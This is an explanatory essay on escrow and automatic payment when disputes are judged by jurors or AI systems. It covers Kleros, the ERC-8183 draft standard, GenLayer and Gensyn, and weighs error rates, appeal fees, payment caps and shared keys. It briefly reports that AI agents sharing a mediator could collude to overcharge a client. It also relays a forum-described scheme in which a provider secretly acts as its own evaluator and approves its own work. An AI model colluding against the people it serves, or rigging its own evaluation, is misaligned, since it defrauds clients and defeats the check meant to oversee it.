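Harsh rules can put people off joining. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) reports that agents playing *Cleanup*, a more complicated game in which they can fine one another, never learned to delegate to a mediator that punished anyone who stayed out. When one agent delegated, the other usually had not, and both received low rewards. Agents did learn to delegate every time to a gentler mediator that intervened only when both had joined. Ordinary escrow resembles the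 gentler version, since nothing happens until both sides agree to the deal.

Language models delegate less reliably. In the four games of *CoopEval*, six models averaged 0.07 by themselves and 0.70 with a mediator they had designed and elected, on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates). GPT-4o, the oldest of them, averaged only 0.24 with the mediator. It sometimes worked out that one move was best but then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". *CoopEval* also warns that cooperation among agents can mean collusion against everyone else. For example, two contractors who delegated their pricing to the same mediator could both charge the client more.

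### One deposit, step by step

The mediator in these games makes the moves itself and only needs to know who has joined. An escrow service can hold the client's payment, but it can't do the contractor's tiling, so someone has to judge whether she has done it.

Kleros runs an escrow system on Ethereum, a public computer network that can hold and transfer digital money. A smart contract holds the deposit and moves it by fixed rules, while human jurors recruited from the public decide disputes. Jurors put down a stake and can lose some of it by voting against the majority, so each has a reason to vote for the answer they expect the others to find obvious. According to Kleros, the system depends on these economic incentives rather than on the honesty of a few individuals.

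| Step | What happens in the shop dispute | What happens if a party does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit | The client locks up $40,000, names the contractor, and sets a deadline and the question for jurors | Without a deposit, there is no escrow |
| End of the work | The client can release the money, or the contractor can send some back | After the deadline, anyone can trigger payment of the whole deposit to the contractor |
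| Dispute | Both pay an arbitration fee | A party that does not pay in time loses the whole deposit |
| Verdict | Jurors find for the client, for the contractor or for neither | Jurors decide without that party's evidence |
| Appeal | Either side can pay for another round | If only one side pays its appeal fee, it wins |
| Release | The program pays out and refunds the winner's arbitration fee | The payment goes through anyway |

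The jurors cannot award $26,000. If they find for one side, it gets the whole $40,000, and if they favour neither, each gets $20,000. If they found for the contractor in 65% of such cases and for the client in the rest, contractors would receive $26,000 on average, but each would get either $40,000 or nothing. The parties can still agree on $26,000, because the contractor can return $14,000 at any time before the dispute starts. They could also make separate deposits for the tiling and the lighting, so that a defect in one would not put payment for the other at risk.

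A party who doesn't respond is at a disadvantage at almost every step. In the American Arbitration Association's service, a client who submits nothing can still win if the contractor's papers are weak. But in Kleros's escrow, a client who misses the deadline for the arbitration fee loses everything before any juror has looked at the case. Kleros's rule stops people from blocking a payment by refusing to take part, but it also penalises anyone who is ill, short of cash or unfamiliar with the software.

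The fee for an appeal is the cost of the new jury plus a surcharge, which can differ between the winner and loser of the previous round. If the jury costs $200 and the loser's surcharge is 100%, the loser pays $400. Outsiders can contribute to either side's fee and share in the proceeds if that side wins, which may help a party with a good case and no money. According to a description of the protocol hosted by the engineering company Nethermind, the number of jurors grows exponentially with each appeal, and the fee grows with it. If three jurors heard the case first and each appeal doubled their number, a third appeal would need 24. The growth is meant to make bribery too expensive, because someone who bribed the first three jurors would have to bribe many more on appeal.

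Under the same rule, a client who wins the first verdict but cannot match the contractor's appeal fee will lose to her. Kleros's developers were still working on the escrow software in May 2026, according to its monthly update (Kleros, 2026). The update does not give the number of cases.

### Paying on an AI's verdict

Software developers now want similar arrangements for AI agents, programs that shop, negotiate and hire services for their owners. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for this, was proposed in February. A client puts money into escrow, a provider submits work, and an evaluator approves or rejects it. If the work is approved, the escrow program pays the provider, and if it is rejected, the program refunds the client. The evaluator can be a person, an AI system, another program or even the client. Because of this flexibility, critics quoted by CryptoSlate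 called the proposal "a job registry with escrowed funds" that has little to do with AI specifically.

According to the draft's security notes, a malicious evaluator can approve or reject work arbitrarily, the standard has no procedure for disputes, and rejection is final. In the *ERC-8183* discussion on the forum Ethereum Magicians, one participant described how a provider could secretly act as the evaluator and approve its own work. The program would then pay the provider and the client would get nothing, although the records would look normal. Another developer in the thread proposed that providers post bonds and that several reviewers hear disputes, because the standard offers no remedy when an evaluator fails.

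The client names the evaluator when creating the job, so a provider who distrusts that evaluator has to turn the job down before starting. An AI agent that accepts hundreds of jobs a day may make that choice without its owner seeing the evaluator's name.

The example code published with the draft also affects who has power in two ways. It lets the service pay the evaluator a share of the price only if the evaluator approves the work, a kind of incentive that the Model Standards forbid for human mediators. It also lets an administrator replace the program or change the fees while the program is holding people's money, so a client who relies on the fixed rules must also trust the administrator not to change them. A company that adopts the standard can avoid both problems by writing its own code.

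If the deadline passes without a decision, anyone can trigger a refund to the client, even if the provider has already delivered the work. The provider can therefore lose the whole payment if the evaluator goes offline and misses the deadline. Kleros's escrow has the opposite default and pays the provider if nobody acts.

The amounts so far seem small. The infrastructure company BlockEden.xyz (2026) reports that an earlier system of this type, run by the AI-agent network Virtuals, handled $3 million in trade between agents. BlockEden.xyz did not say how much of that depended on an AI's judgement of the work, and nobody appears to have checked the figure independently.

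GenLayer, a network designed for AI verdicts, has made the most ambitious announcement. On 10 July 2026, the GenLayer Foundation and 26 other companies launched Internet Court, an open standard that connects existing tools for contracts, escrow and disputes. The Sociable's *GenLayer, 26 companies launch Internet Court for AI agent disputes* (2026) describes the plan and discloses a business connection to a company in the article. GenLayer's *The Adjudication Layer for the Agentic Economy* argues that the payment systems Coinbase, Visa, Google and others have built for AI agents handle successful sales but provide no way to resolve disputes.

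On GenLayer, one validator (a computer that runs a language model) proposes a verdict and others vote on it. If most agree, the network accepts the verdict provisionally. According to the investment company DAIC Capital, anyone can then post a bond to appeal, which doubles the number of validators. Appeals can continue until the time limit runs out, after which the result is final.

Forbes Hrvatska reports that Internet Court has only limited uses so far, such as helping Collective Memory, a social platform that pays users for photographs, to assess disputed images. In an undated post, GenLayer said its main network had not yet launched, so it is unclear how much real money has been transferred because of its verdicts.

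The clearest working example of a payment that depends on an AI's verdict is the betting platform Delphi. It has run on the computing network Gensyn since April 2026, according to CryptoNinjas' *Gensyn Mainnet Goes Live as Delphi AI Markets Launch* (2026). Users bet on a question, an AI system decides the answer, and a program pays the winners. This is automatic enforcement, but the bettors do no work for each other. They also all know the question before they bet, whereas a contractor and a client often discover only afterwards that they understood "finished" differently.

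No operator appears to have published how many two-party escrow payments a language model has decided, or the details of any that were disputed.

### How much a second opinion from AI adds

Pulzo's *Nace Internet Court* mentions research on Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. Language models reached the right result for about 90% of questions, but they were poor at predicting which results people would contest. If models were wrong equally often about escrow disputes, about one disputed payment in ten would go to the wrong party. The error rate for escrow could be higher, because many bets concern public events with clear outcomes, while people take an escrow case to a judge only when they disagree.

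Asking several models may help. If five models each have a 90% chance of being right and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 99.1% of the time. But models that learned from similar text tend to misread the same clause. If all five always made the same mistakes, the majority would be right only 90% of the time, and doubling the validators on appeal would not help. GenLayer uses different models, which should make their mistakes less alike, though measuring by how much would take tests on real disputes.

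Gensyn addresses a different problem, that of an operator who secretly uses another model or ignores the agreed instructions. According to Blockworks' *Gensyn Token Transparency Filing*, each of Gensyn's AI decisions comes with a receipt that lets anyone rerun the model and get exactly the same result, which can expose such an operator. The mediator in Hörner and colleagues' theory could break her own rule without either party noticing, and receipts would make that much harder. They do not help a contractor who lost because the agreed model misinterpreted an invoice, since rerunning the model reproduces the same mistake.

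### When the money moves first

Automatic payment changes who has to go to court. If a lawsuit costs the person who brings it $8,000 and has an 80% chance of recovering the disputed amount, it is not financially worth suing over less than $10,000.

| | The winner has to ask a court | The program pays at once |
|---|---|---|
| The ruling is right | If the loser will not pay, claims under $10,000 go unpaid | The winner already has the money |
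| The ruling is wrong | The loser can keep the money unless the winner sues | The loser has to sue, so errors under $10,000 stand |

The case for automatic enforcement is strongest for small claims. Suppose 100 rulings each order a client to pay a contractor $500, and 90 of them are right. If payment is voluntary and 30% of clients refuse regardless of the merits, 27 contractors don't receive money they have earned and seven clients pay money they don't owe, for a total of 34 wrong outcomes. If the program pays immediately, only the ten wrong rulings lead to wrong outcomes.

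In practice, clients may refuse to pay more often when the ruling is wrong, in which case refusal works as an informal appeal. But suppose they refused after all ten wrong rulings. If they also refused after more than ten of the right ones, automatic payment would still produce fewer wrong outcomes.

The argument is weaker for a dispute as large as the one over the shop. A contractor with a good claim to $30,000 would find it worthwhile to sue, so she needs escrow less. If the program released all $40,000 to her by mistake, the client would have overpaid by $10,000, and a lawsuit to recover it would only break even. If an arbitrator had made the same mistake, the client would still have the money. A court would rarely correct the award, but the client could bargain for a discount because the contractor would have to spend money to collect it. Escrow also burdens the client when nothing goes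 wrong, because he has to part with $40,000 before the work begins.

Strangers have the most to gain from escrow and automatic enforcement. In an example from Kleros presentation slides published by the World Intellectual Property Organization, Alice hires Bob through an online forum without knowing who he is. If they have a dispute over $500, she cannot realistically take him to court. GenLayer's founders make a similar argument about disputes worth up to about $10,000. One of them told Forbes Hrvatska that a verdict might cost a few cents, and The Sociable contrasts GenLayer's speed with the 344 days that an American civil dispute takes on average.

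However, Alice cannot find Bob after a wrong verdict either. Her chance of recovering the money is close to zero, so she has no reason to sue over an error of any size. People who cannot use a court have the most to gain from automatic enforcement, but they are also the least able to undo its mistakes.

### Delays and caps

The simplest safeguard is a delay between the verdict and the payment, so that the loser can object while the money is still in escrow. This is much easier than recovering it from someone who has spent it. GenLayer's appeal period provides this delay, but the example code for *ERC-8183* pays in the same step in which the evaluator approves the work.

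Crapis and colleagues let a client attach an extra program, called a hook, that can block an approval, for example to impose a waiting period or require a second opinion. A hook cannot block the refund that becomes available after the deadline, so that a faulty hook never traps the client's money. But a dishonest client could choose a hook that blocks every approval, receive the work, wait for the deadline and take the money back. The example code reduces this risk by accepting only hooks that the administrator has approved, which gives the administrator even more control. A fairer rule would extend the deadline whenever a hook blocked an approval.

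Waiting also hurts the winner. A contractor who needs the money to pay her tiler may accept a lower settlement to avoid a month of appeals, so the length of the delay affects the bargaining even if nobody appeals.

A cap limits how much money one verdict can release. A sensible cap would exclude disputes large enough for a court to handle at reasonable cost, about $10,000 with the figures above. But a cap on each case does little about a mistake that affects many cases at once. If an update makes a model approve unfinished work, it could release $5 million across 10,000 jobs at $500 each before anyone notices. A limit on the total that one evaluator can release in a day would stop the losses sooner. So would a power to pause all payments, though whoever holds it can also withhold money from people who have won. Kleros reported that its developers decided in May 2026 to keep such a pause in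 the new version of their court because they consider it critical for security.

For valuable jobs, the draft standard suggests relying on reputation, or on a stake that the evaluator can lose for misconduct. The stake has to be large compared with the job. If an evaluator has staked $1,000 on a $40,000 contract, a contractor with a bad case could pay $5,000 for a favourable verdict, and both would profit even if the evaluator lost the stake.

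### Human appeals and shared keys

Letting people hear appeals would help with mistakes that all the models share. Internet Court connects to both Kleros and GenLayer, so human jurors could in principle review an AI's verdict. Models are poor at predicting which results people will contest, so the parties would have to decide when to request human review.

The appeal fee determines who can afford to appeal. Suppose a contractor has wrongly lost a $500 payment and an appeal costs $100, which she gets back if she wins. Appealing is worth the risk if her chance of winning is better than one in six. If the fee were $500, she would need a better than even chance, and some contractors with good cases would give up. The money also has to stay frozen until the appeal is decided, or the appeal can only establish who should have received it. Jurors should ideally decide before they see the AI's verdict,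 because they might otherwise follow it even when it is wrong, as many of the radiologists did with wrong suggestions.

Another safeguard splits control of the money among several keyholders, so that a payment needs more than one signature. Kleros uses this arrangement for changes to its own system. In 2026, its voters approved a new court, but the transaction to create it contained an error that seemed to put the court in the wrong place. The transaction did not go through, and Kleros's developers began drafting a corrected proposal. A program that carried out the vote automatically might have executed the faulty transaction.

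In an escrow for the shop dispute, the contractor, the client and an AI system could each hold one key, with any two needed to release the money. This improves on a single evaluator because the parties can settle without the AI if they agree, and the AI cannot take the money by itself. If they disagree, though, each will sign only for the outcome that favours them, so the AI's signature decides every contested payment.

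If a human reviewer held a fourth key and three signatures were needed, the contractor would have to convince the reviewer as well as the AI. If those two disagreed, the money would stay locked until the deadline, and the program would need a default rule for what happens then. If the default were a refund, the client would get his money back with only one of them on his side.
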